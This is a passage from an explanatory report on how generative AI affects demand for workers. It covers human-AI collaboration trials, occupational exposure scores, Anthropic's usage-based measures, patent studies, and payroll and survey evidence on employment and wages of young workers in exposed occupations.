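| AI's accuracy | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net effect of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 150 | 28 | +122 |
| 95 percent | 25 | 38 | −13 |

The checker is equally skilled in both rows, but with the better AI she does more harm than good. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found something similar in the August 2026 version of their fact-checking paper, when they estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. A person may still be worth having if she catches the rare mistakes that do the most harm, a benefit that average accuracy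 does not measure.

Most of these experiments don't test the routine-task argument directly, because the person and the AI do the same task instead of different ones. If radiologists read X-rays no better with AI, we learn little about whether cheap X-ray readings make their advice to other doctors more valuable. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

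### What happens to the value of expertise

If AI helps beginners most, experts lose some of their advantage. Suppose an experienced support agent solves three problems an hour and a beginner solves 1.5, so an employer would pay the expert up to twice as much. If AI raises the beginner's output by 36 percent, to about two problems an hour, and does nothing for the expert, the expert is worth only about one and a half times as much as the beginner. The pay gap could narrow because beginners earn more or because experts earn less. If AI lets many more people do the job, as Uber did with taxi driving, competition will tend to hold down beginners' pay too.

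The support agents' employer also trained the assistant on its experts' chats. According to managers, bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay. An expert whose chats improved everyone else's work would not necessarily earn more for it. The company still needed those chats, but the best agents copied the assistant's suggestions more and more often, even though this slightly reduced the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that the assistant may then have fewer original solutions to learn from.

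A smaller gap between workers does not always mean that the weaker ones have become more skilled. In Noy and Zhang's trial, the gap between better and worse writers halved, but most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and point out that an employer could automate such work. By contrast, the support agents who stayed faster when the AI was down had apparently learned something they could use without it.

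AI does not always help weaker workers most. In Kim and Moon's study of 349 Korean students, which the review describes, ChatGPT lowered mathematics scores and harmed the weakest students most because they could not tell when its answers were wrong. For complex tasks, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether more or less skilled workers benefit more.

These results may conflict because skill at a task differs from skill at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker participants by about 59 percent. But the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew got better answers from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that AI substitutes for the ability to solve problems alone and complements the ability to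 collaborate with it.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, reached a similar conclusion in a trial with 179 university students. Some spent three days studying a technical subject with ChatGPT, while others used textbooks, videos and other sources. ChatGPT raised test scores on average. Students' skill in using AI predicted who gained, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Those with little skill in using AI gained little or even did worse. However, the students rated this skill themselves before the trial, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence or enthusiasm. Employers may pay extra for people who use AI well, but only while such people are scarce.

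### Why trials cannot measure the demand for workers

A trial holds fixed most of what determines whether employers want more workers. The participants already have jobs or are paid to take part, and nobody lowers prices or changes staff numbers in response to the results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of the people the company hired. They write that the company might respond to more productive beginners by hiring more of them, or by developing AI that replaces them.

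If agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour and customers have the same number of problems, the company needs 13 percent fewer hours of work. To keep everyone busy, it would need 15 percent more problems to solve. But solving problems faster does not give software users more of them, so the extra problems would have to come from new customers. The assistant also made new agents less likely to quit, which would reduce hiring even if the company kept the same number of staff.

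Trials also compare people who have AI with people who don't. A trial that gives AI to a few hundred people can measure how much more they produce, but not how far prices would fall once all their competitors had it too, as in the earlier copywriter example.

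## How can one tell which jobs AI complements?

Experiments cover only a few occupations at a time, so to compare hundreds of occupations, economists give each one a score. Older task scores measured how routine a job was. Most newer ones measure exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. These scores do not distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them.

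### Two exposure scores

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built a widely used score of occupations' exposure to AI, based on 52 abilities that jobs require. They estimated how far the main applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, overlap with each ability. An occupation's exposure is the average overlap, weighted by how common and how important each ability is in that occupation. Guarascio and Reljic (2025), in *AI and employment in Europe*, call this score "agnostic" about whether AI complements or substitutes for labour.

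Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored tasks instead of abilities. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task, with no loss of quality. They rated a task E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it would need extra software, and E0 if it could not do it at all. The main score for an occupation is:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

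Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each rating. Tasks that O*NET lists as core count twice as much as supplemental ones. The table shows the scoring for a simplified job, an assistant in a doctor's practice. The rating for drug refills is real, and the others are invented.

| Task | Rating | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters to patients | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
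| Authorising drug refills | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Updating records after a visit | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Taking blood samples | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordering supplies | E2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleaning instruments | E0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The job gets 5.5 points out of 10, so β is 0.55. It would be 0.4 if only the E1 tasks counted, and 0.7 if the E2 tasks counted in full. Measured by β, about 19 percent of US workers are in occupations where at least half of the tasks are exposed.

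Halving the time a task takes can raise or lower the demand for labour, as in the earlier translation example. Eloundou and colleagues state that their measure does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

The ratings are also rough. The human raters mostly knew language models well but not the occupations, and their ratings matched GPT-4's only about two thirds of the time. Barbers are rated as fairly exposed because the score takes little account of how important each task is to the job. The ratings date from early 2023, so they understate what AI can do now.

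### Jobs where people want a person in charge

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) tried to add the missing distinction with an index of complementarity. It is based on how much training a job needs and on O*NET's descriptions of working conditions, such as how much people deal with others face to face, how responsible they are for other people's safety, and how serious their mistakes can be. Judges and clerks, for example, are both highly exposed to AI, but clerks score low on complementarity and judges score high, since few societies would let software pass sentence unsupervised.

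The index measures obstacles to replacing people, which is only part of complementarity. A court may be unwilling to replace its judges and still have no reason to appoint more. Customers can also bypass these obstacles. The index would count face-to-face contact as an obstacle to replacing bank tellers, but tellers lost work when customers stopped visiting branches.

AI may also complement workers more in some countries than in others. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of reports on how people use Claude, cites the IMF's point that workers in poorer countries may lack the skills and infrastructure that would let AI help them. Anthropic had previously found that people in poorer countries delegate more to Claude, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks.

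### What people do with Claude

Anthropic looks at how people use AI instead of how they could use it. Its software sorts conversations with Claude into five types, two of which count as automating and three as augmenting. In the automating types, the person gives a direct instruction ("translate this document") or only sends back corrections. In the augmenting types, the person develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

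On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, about 49 percent of conversations in mid-2025 were automating use and 47 percent were augmenting use. By November 2025, augmenting use led by 52 percent to 45, as Anthropic (2026) reported in January. It reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to PPC Land. When businesses connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of the use was automating, according to a 2025 Anthropic report. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows were sorted.

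These shares come from users of one company's products, and much of what they use them for is not paid work. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations in the February sample were personal and another 12 percent were coursework.

The split also depends on which product people use. According to the June report, people writing a blog post in Anthropic's chat products typically go back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those using Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, typically give one instruction. A writer who switched from chat to Claude Code would move from augmenting to automating use, although her employer might need her as much as before.

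### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined β with the usage data into a score they call observed exposure. A task counts if it is feasible according to β and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automating use gets full weight and augmenting use gets half, and each task counts in proportion to the time it takes.

Suppose the doctor's assistant spends 10 percent of her time on letters, where people mostly use AI to augment their work, and 20 percent on records, where they use it to automate the work. The letters contribute 5 points and the records 20. Drug refills contribute nothing, because Massenkoff and McCrory have not seen anyone use Claude for them. If people don't use AI for her other tasks either, her observed exposure is 25 percent.

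A worker at a water company, by comparison, spends half his time answering questions about bills and half reading meters. Companies have built the extra software AI needs to answer the questions and have automated that task, but AI cannot read the meters.

| | Doctor's assistant | Water company worker |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Observed exposure | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Work context | Close contact with patients, costly mistakes | Little close contact, cheaper mistakes |

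The assistant is more exposed on the first measure and less exposed on the second. An index like the IMF's would suggest that AI is more likely to help her than him.

Real occupations also look different depending on the measure. Language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, according to Massenkoff and McCrory, but observed exposure in those jobs is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, yet Frey and Osborne considered software engineering fairly safe in 2013. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which covers older kinds of automation as well as AI, separates tasks that machines would only take over from tasks where they would only help. In one group of countries, it rates 90 percent of bank tellers' work as exposed, and machines would only take over in 77 percent of that exposed work.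 Air traffic controllers rank near the top of the same group's list for help, but tasks where machines would only help make up about a tenth of their work.

Observed exposure has an advantage over β as a guide to job losses because it is related to official employment projections, while β alone is not. In occupations where observed exposure is 10 percentage points higher, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth 0.6 points lower over the decade to 2034. But the two forecasts agree only slightly, and such agreement is weaker evidence than a match with actual employment.

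The half weight for augmenting use is harder to justify. A job in which people use AI to augment 60 percent of the work gets the same score as one in which they use it to automate 30 percent. If augmenting use raises demand for workers, it should lower a score meant to indicate displacement. If it reduces demand as much as automating use does, it should count in full. Massenkoff and McCrory compromise between these possibilities, and the data on use cannot show which is right.

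The score also measures how many tasks AI covers, weighted by how long they take, not how many hours people spend using it. Two occupations can therefore have the same observed exposure even if workers in one use AI all day and those in the other use it for ten minutes. Meng and Chen (2026) stress this difference in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*. Employed Americans used generative AI for only about 4 to 6 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026.

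### Patents that help and patents that replace

Patents provide a longer record. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They used the task lists in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to represent what workers put in, and the Census Bureau's index of detailed job titles to represent what the occupation produces. They classed a patent as automation if its text resembled an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembled the job titles.

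| Patent | Closest match | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Method of strengthening fingernails | The job title "Technician, fingernail" | Augmentation |
| Efficient conversion of solar power | The job title "Solar photovoltaic electrician" | Augmentation |
| Wash-and-wear coat | Tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers | Automation |
| Automatic mail-processing machine | Tasks of mail handlers | Automation |

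A patent can belong to both classes or neither, and occupations with many patents of one kind tended to have many of the other. Even so, the two kinds had opposite effects. Between 1940 and 2018, employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. New job titles also appeared where there was more augmentation, but automation did not predict them.

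Inventors may target occupations that are already growing, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Autor, Chin and colleagues used only the changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. Augmentation still raised employment, and automation still reduced it. This is better evidence of complementarity than an exposure score, because the researchers classified the patents by their text alone and then checked what happened to the workers.

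The harm from automation appears to have grown since 1980, while the benefit from augmentation has not. Autor, Chin and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because their measures are better at ranking occupations than at gauging the size of differences.

Matching texts can also mislead. A nail-strengthening product might create work for salons, or it might let customers look after their nails at home. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) applies the method to AI patents. It links one patent for forecasting solar power to both the job title "solar thermal installer" and the task of simulating how well a solar system will perform. The same invention may therefore create work for installers and take it from the people who run simulations.

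Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, measured the effects of automating and augmenting AI in the United States from 2015 to 2022. To estimate causal effects, he used AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States. Automating AI reduced new work, employment and wages in low-skilled occupations, while augmenting AI led to new kinds of work and higher wages in high-skilled ones. This fits the older pattern of computers helping educated workers, but the study period ends in the year ChatGPT appeared, so it provides little evidence about generative AI.

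### Does it matter how routine the job is?

If AI works like earlier computers, exposure should be worse for people in routine jobs than for others. Guarascio and Reljic tested this on employment in EU countries from 2012 to 2022, using the exposure score by Felten et al. Overall, employment grew 0.46 percentage points a year faster in occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for workers' education, age and other characteristics.

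Guarascio and Reljic then let the relationship differ for occupations made up mainly of routine cognitive tasks, such as clerical work. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.70 points more annual growth in other occupations but only 0.15 points more in the routine ones. The 0.55-point gap has a standard error of 0.58, so it is not statistically significant, and they conclude that AI benefits routine cognitive jobs as much as non-routine ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points less annual growth in routine jobs to 0.6 points more, which is compatible with both the routine-task argument and its opposite.

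The link between exposure and growth was statistically significant only in two groups of countries with strong records of innovation, which include Sweden, Germany and France. That might mean firms there use AI better. But exposed occupations include many finance and legal professionals, and demand for them may have grown faster in those economies even without AI.

Some researchers infer complementarity from pay. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) reports that German wages grew faster between 2012 and 2019 in occupations that were more susceptible to AI, and treats this as a sign that AI makes workers more productive. This inference assumes that people in those occupations were using AI. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, drew on data about actual AI use and found that exposure predicts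 slightly higher wages in the United States. Well-paid, educated people are also more likely to encounter AI at work, so higher pay may partly explain the exposure.

### Why augmenting use need not raise demand

A marketing manager might spend an hour improving an advertisement with Claude instead of paying a copywriter. Anthropic would record this as augmenting use. It would also assign the conversation to copywriting, because it cannot be sure of the user's job and matches each task to the occupation that usually does it. Copywriters would then appear to be getting help from AI, even though one of them had lost a commission because of it.

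This may be common. In a survey Anthropic published in June, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude largely for other kinds of work, some of which they might once have given to colleagues or suppliers. Private conversations can have the same effect. In Frey's boiler example, the homeowner's question to a chatbot would count as learning, and so as augmenting use.

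Automating use can also be good for a worker. A consultant who hands all her data cleaning to Claude may gain through Gans's focus mechanism, because she has more time for her clients. The survey respondents who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. But they were judging their own prospects, and people who like AI may both delegate more and expect more from it.

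Augmenting use of AI can reduce demand for an occupation even when the users work in that occupation. If five copywriters each produce 25 percent more with AI and the firm needs no more copy than before, it can leave the next vacancy unfilled, and the remaining four will still appear in the data as augmenting users. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

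## What has happened to employment in the jobs most exposed to generative AI?

Economists largely agree that the occupations most exposed to generative AI have not lost jobs on a large scale. In the United States, employment in those occupations has fallen since 2022 among workers in their early twenties, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused.

### Young workers in US payroll records

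Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by the exposure score β and compare employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

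Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent over that period, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, but the result was different for people aged 22 to 25.

| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
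| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with that of other young workers, it would have reached 110. It was 89, a relative shortfall of 19 percent. The actual number of jobs young people held in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent decline, and a later version reported 16 percent. Those estimates adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms. The 19 percent figure does not, so it isn't directly comparable with them. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in about a year.

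Firms have mainly hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs in the most exposed occupations has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed ones.

A relative gap can exaggerate the loss, because someone who moves from one group to the other counts twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now number 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, although everyone still has work. There is little sign of such movement on a large scale, since young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew no faster than that of older workers. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2 percent.

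The pattern is similar in government records. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares detailed industries within states instead of occupations. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 12 percent (Meng and Chen quote 12.4 percent) in the most exposed fifth in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries.

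Tucker also attributes most of the decline to fewer hires. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer employees to divide by. A firm with 100 employees that hires 20 people a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If its staff shrinks to 80, it can hire just 16 and still have the same rate.

The timing of the decline is hard to explain. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. According to Meng and Chen, once Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjust for shocks to firms, the decline in the payroll data becomes statistically detectable only in 2024. Employers may have hired less in early 2023 because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time.

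Exposed industries may also be growing while they hire fewer beginners. Johnston and Makridis compared each local industry with the same industry in other states, as one of them describes in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*. Where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher. That would fit a strong productivity effect. It would also be compatible with Tucker's result, because an industry can add experienced staff faster than it cuts entry-level jobs.

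### Studies that found little or no change

Several studies of the whole workforce have found no clear relative decline in exposed occupations. They include work by the Budget Lab at Yale, by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, and by Bharat Chandar, who also co-wrote the payroll study. Money reports that the Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found AI's effect on the overall job market "nearly indiscernible".

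These results are consistent with the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in its sample. If they hold 8 percent of an occupation's jobs and 11 percent of those jobs disappear, the occupation loses less than 1 percent of its employment. A decline that small would be hard to detect in a household survey.

Unemployment figures may also miss the change because surveys generally assign unemployed people to the last job they held. A graduate who has never worked and cannot find a programming job is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory, who devised the observed-exposure score, found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations, though they could have detected only a rise of about one percentage point or more. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison and estimated a rise of 0.2 percentage points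 (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.58). Eckhardt and Goldschlag found small increases with some exposure measures but did not attribute them to AI.

The most detailed records come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024, then compared workers who used chatbots at work with those who did not.

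Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to, but they already earned more before chatbots existed, and the gap did not grow afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent in either direction. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day.

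The work within these jobs did change. Most chatbot users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other tasks. About 17 percent of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. These new tasks may be early signs of the new work that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider important for the demand for labour, but they had not yet measurably raised pay.

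A comparison of users with non-users would miss any effect that reached both groups, such as lower demand for all journalists. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed stable at about 20 percent. Their survey also covered only people employed in mid-2024, so the results for individual workers leave out anyone who had failed to find a job in these occupations. Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, though firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

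The Danish results are only weak evidence for or against complementarity. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated average time savings of 3 percent. Even if employers had passed the whole gain on to workers, pay would have risen by only about 3 percent.

### Could something else explain the decline among the young?

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage hiring, but they usually have the most effect on occupations such as construction, which have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap shrank when they accounted for interest rates and other differences between occupations.

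| Accounted for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed group relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Education | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. However, the measure of each occupation's sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the decline among the young, which would still leave a decline of about 9 percent to explain.

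A slump in the technology sector is unlikely to explain most of the pattern. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could also have hurt young programmers, but the payroll results are similar when either computer occupations or technology firms are excluded. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that about 10 percent of young college graduates work in technology, almost the same share as among all graduates.

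The Institute attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low rate of hiring across the economy. When firms neither hire nor dismiss many people, those who already have jobs are fairly safe, but newcomers struggle to find work. This could produce a gap between more and less exposed occupations even without AI, because exposed jobs more often need a degree and so rely more on people who start work at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree and among people aged 18 to 21.

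Education is the most serious alternative explanation in the table. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. In a larger set of firms followed only since 2021, it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. The disruption of schooling during the pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be especially good at the kind of work that graduates learn from books, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

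Findings on whether remote work explains the link between AI and entry-level hiring differ by data source. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, and found that the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work largely disappeared.

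Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office workers could keep working during the pandemic. This relative employment had returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has since fallen about 17 points below that level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic boom would have stopped at the pre-boom level. This is a good argument against the boom as a full explanation, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT changed the trend, because the relative decline was about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. A slower process that began in 2020 could have continued through both periods.

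Meng and Chen add that young workers in the same kinds of occupation suffered similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Generative AI did not exist then, so these jobs may simply be vulnerable when hiring is weak. This time total employment at the payroll firms was growing, but newcomers can face recession-like conditions whenever firms hire few people.

In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the employment gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, but it was 13 points in comparable payroll data. The confidence interval for the survey estimate runs from a relative decline of 5.5 points to a relative gain of 1.1. Changes to the survey's population weights may account for some of the difference between the two sources. ADP's customers in the payroll sample are larger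 than the average US firm, and the main analysis includes only those that stayed in the data throughout.

The payroll and survey data match much more closely for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most for education, health and public administration. The evidence for a decline is therefore strongest in white-collar business jobs, and it doesn't support applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

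Comparisons within firms have also become less certain. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that young people's employment in the most exposed group had fallen by about 12 percent after adjusting for shocks to each firm. With improved data and the same rules for selecting firms, the estimated fall is about 5 percent and could be due to chance. The estimated fall for the second most exposed group is still about 12 percent.

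Young workers' prospects in exposed white-collar jobs have clearly worsened, and no single explanation other than AI accounts for all of the decline. But AI could be responsible for most of it or for a fairly small part. The strongest evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it in different occupations. That evidence also bears most directly on whether AI complements workers.

### Who loses when people use AI to automate?

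Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure how much of each occupation's AI use was automating and how much was augmenting. They estimated how employment growth varied with each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table shows how much employment growth differs when an occupation's share of automating or augmenting use is one standard deviation higher.

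| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 percent | +1.6 percent (could be chance) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 percent | +1.0 percent (could be chance) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 percent (could be chance) | +2.4 percent |
| 50 and over | −0.6 percent (could be chance) | +1.5 percent (weak evidence) |

Later data on AI use give similar results. It is hard to explain the age pattern by interest rates or remote work alone, since there is no obvious reason either would affect young people mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The pattern suggests that AI substitutes for beginners in some occupations and complements experienced workers in others.

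The evidence for substitution is stronger than the evidence for complementarity. The employment loss associated with automating use among the youngest workers is about four times the gain associated with augmenting use among people in their forties. Employment of experienced workers also grew at roughly the same rate in more and less exposed occupations. If AI greatly increased demand for these workers, we would expect their employment to grow faster in the more exposed occupations. Augmenting use does not by itself show higher demand, as the example of the manager who writes her own advertisement with Claude shows.

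Employment among older workers may also have stayed stable because firms that need fewer people find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss staff. A fall in demand for workers of all ages would then show up first among the young. In the payroll data, though, firms have cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to keep their numbers steady, and have not done this with other groups.

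The difference may arise because beginners rely more on what they learned from textbooks, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score 7,514 job descriptions by how much each job relied on codified knowledge, which people can learn from documents, and on tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that relied heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and older workers grew faster in jobs that relied heavily on tacit knowledge.

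This resembles Polanyi's argument, but here the boundary separates workers in the same occupation as well as tasks. After controlling for education, the link for young workers is no longer statistically significant, while the link for experienced workers remains.

### What can an estimate near zero rule out?

An estimate close to zero may mean that AI has had no effect on employment, or that the data are too imprecise to reveal one. Meng and Chen tried to work out how large an effect some of the null results could hide. That depends on how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using it, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. In a 40-hour week, that is about 1 hour 40 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes of use, and 34 to 53 minutes saved.

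Meng and Chen then consider an extreme case, "full conversion", in which employers turn all the time saved into lower employment. Even then, total employment would fall by only about 2 percent. The drop would be larger in occupations that use AI more, so comparing occupations might detect it.

They applied this test to their own version of the Budget Lab's comparison, using Current Population Survey data from 2022 to 2026.

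1. They assume that the share of work people do with AI rises in proportion to the occupation's observed exposure. On that assumption, their figures imply that workers in the more exposed group do about 13 percent more of their work with AI than those in the less exposed group.
2. People save about 0.36 hours for each hour they use AI. The more exposed group therefore saves about 4.6 percent more of its working time (0.36 × 13, before rounding).
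3. If employers converted all of that saving into job losses, employment in the more exposed group would fall by about 4.6 percent relative to the other.
4. The estimated change is a relative gain of 1.3 percent, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of nearly 8 percent. A loss of 4.6 percent lies inside it.

The data therefore cannot rule out full conversion. Meng and Chen express the same result as a fall in employment of up to 0.39 percent for every 1 percent of work done with AI, slightly more than the 0.36 percent that full conversion requires. In their version of Chandar's comparison, employment could have fallen by up to 0.45 percent and full conversion requires 0.35 percent, so that result rules out even less.

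The same interval is also consistent with complementarity, since this comparison could not have ruled out a 5 percent rise in employment in exposed occupations due to AI. The best estimate is a small gain, so the data do not suggest that full conversion happened. But the null result does not prove that these jobs are safe.

The result for the Budget Lab comparison is close and depends on several choices that Meng and Chen made after they knew the main findings. In one variant, an earlier calculation with 499 simulated samples seemed to exclude full conversion, but a later one with nearly 2 million did not.

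The assumption about AI use matters more. If the difference in use between the two groups were just over 10 percent larger than assumed, the data would rule out full conversion. But across 22 broad groups of occupations, use rises only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as assumed, although this estimate is imprecise. If the same were true of detailed occupations, full conversion would reduce relative employment by only about 1 percent, and the survey would have almost no chance of detecting it.

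Surveys of workers also cannot count the hours of work that AI has taken over entirely. If software answers customers' questions without an agent, no agent reports saving time, so AI could displace more hours of work than workers report saving.

More precise records can narrow the range. Meng and Chen calculate from Danish data that, if several assumptions hold, job losses among young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use equalled at most about a third of the time saved. That would rule out the possibility that all the time saved at those workplaces turned into job losses up to the end of 2024. It does not show what would happen at higher levels of use.

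### Has pay fallen instead?

If firms need less of some kind of labour, they may hold down pay instead of cutting jobs. Several news reports in 2026 suggested that they were doing so. Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) offered lower pay as a possible reason for the sabotage. *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese account of a CNBC story, reported that AI was already affecting wages.

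Both articles rely on the same study by the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), which compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on actual AI use. It reports a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. It also estimates that 5.8 million workers are losing $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. That loss suggests that pay is 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise be, since a 6.7 percent cut in a growth rate of two or three percent would cost workers far less.

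The losses are largest for the lowest-paid workers. Edlich and Slok find losses of 10.7 percent for the bottom quarter of earners and 24.3 percent for service workers, but no significant effect for top earners. However, only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to 凤凰网科技, so these subgroup figures may reflect changes in a few occupations, whatever the cause.

Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that when AI makes software cheaper, customers can spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for other workers. Part of the gap would then come from those workers' gains rather than exposed workers' losses, as with the Swedish estimates. Daron Acemoglu also sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected the pay of any group, though he expects its effects in the United States to appear more in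 wages than in employment.

The payroll study found the opposite, with lower employment for young people and little change in base pay. The two studies are hard to reconcile. Young people usually earn less than their colleagues, so hiring fewer of them should raise an occupation's average pay. But base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in some highly exposed jobs. A firm could cut these without any change appearing in the payroll study.

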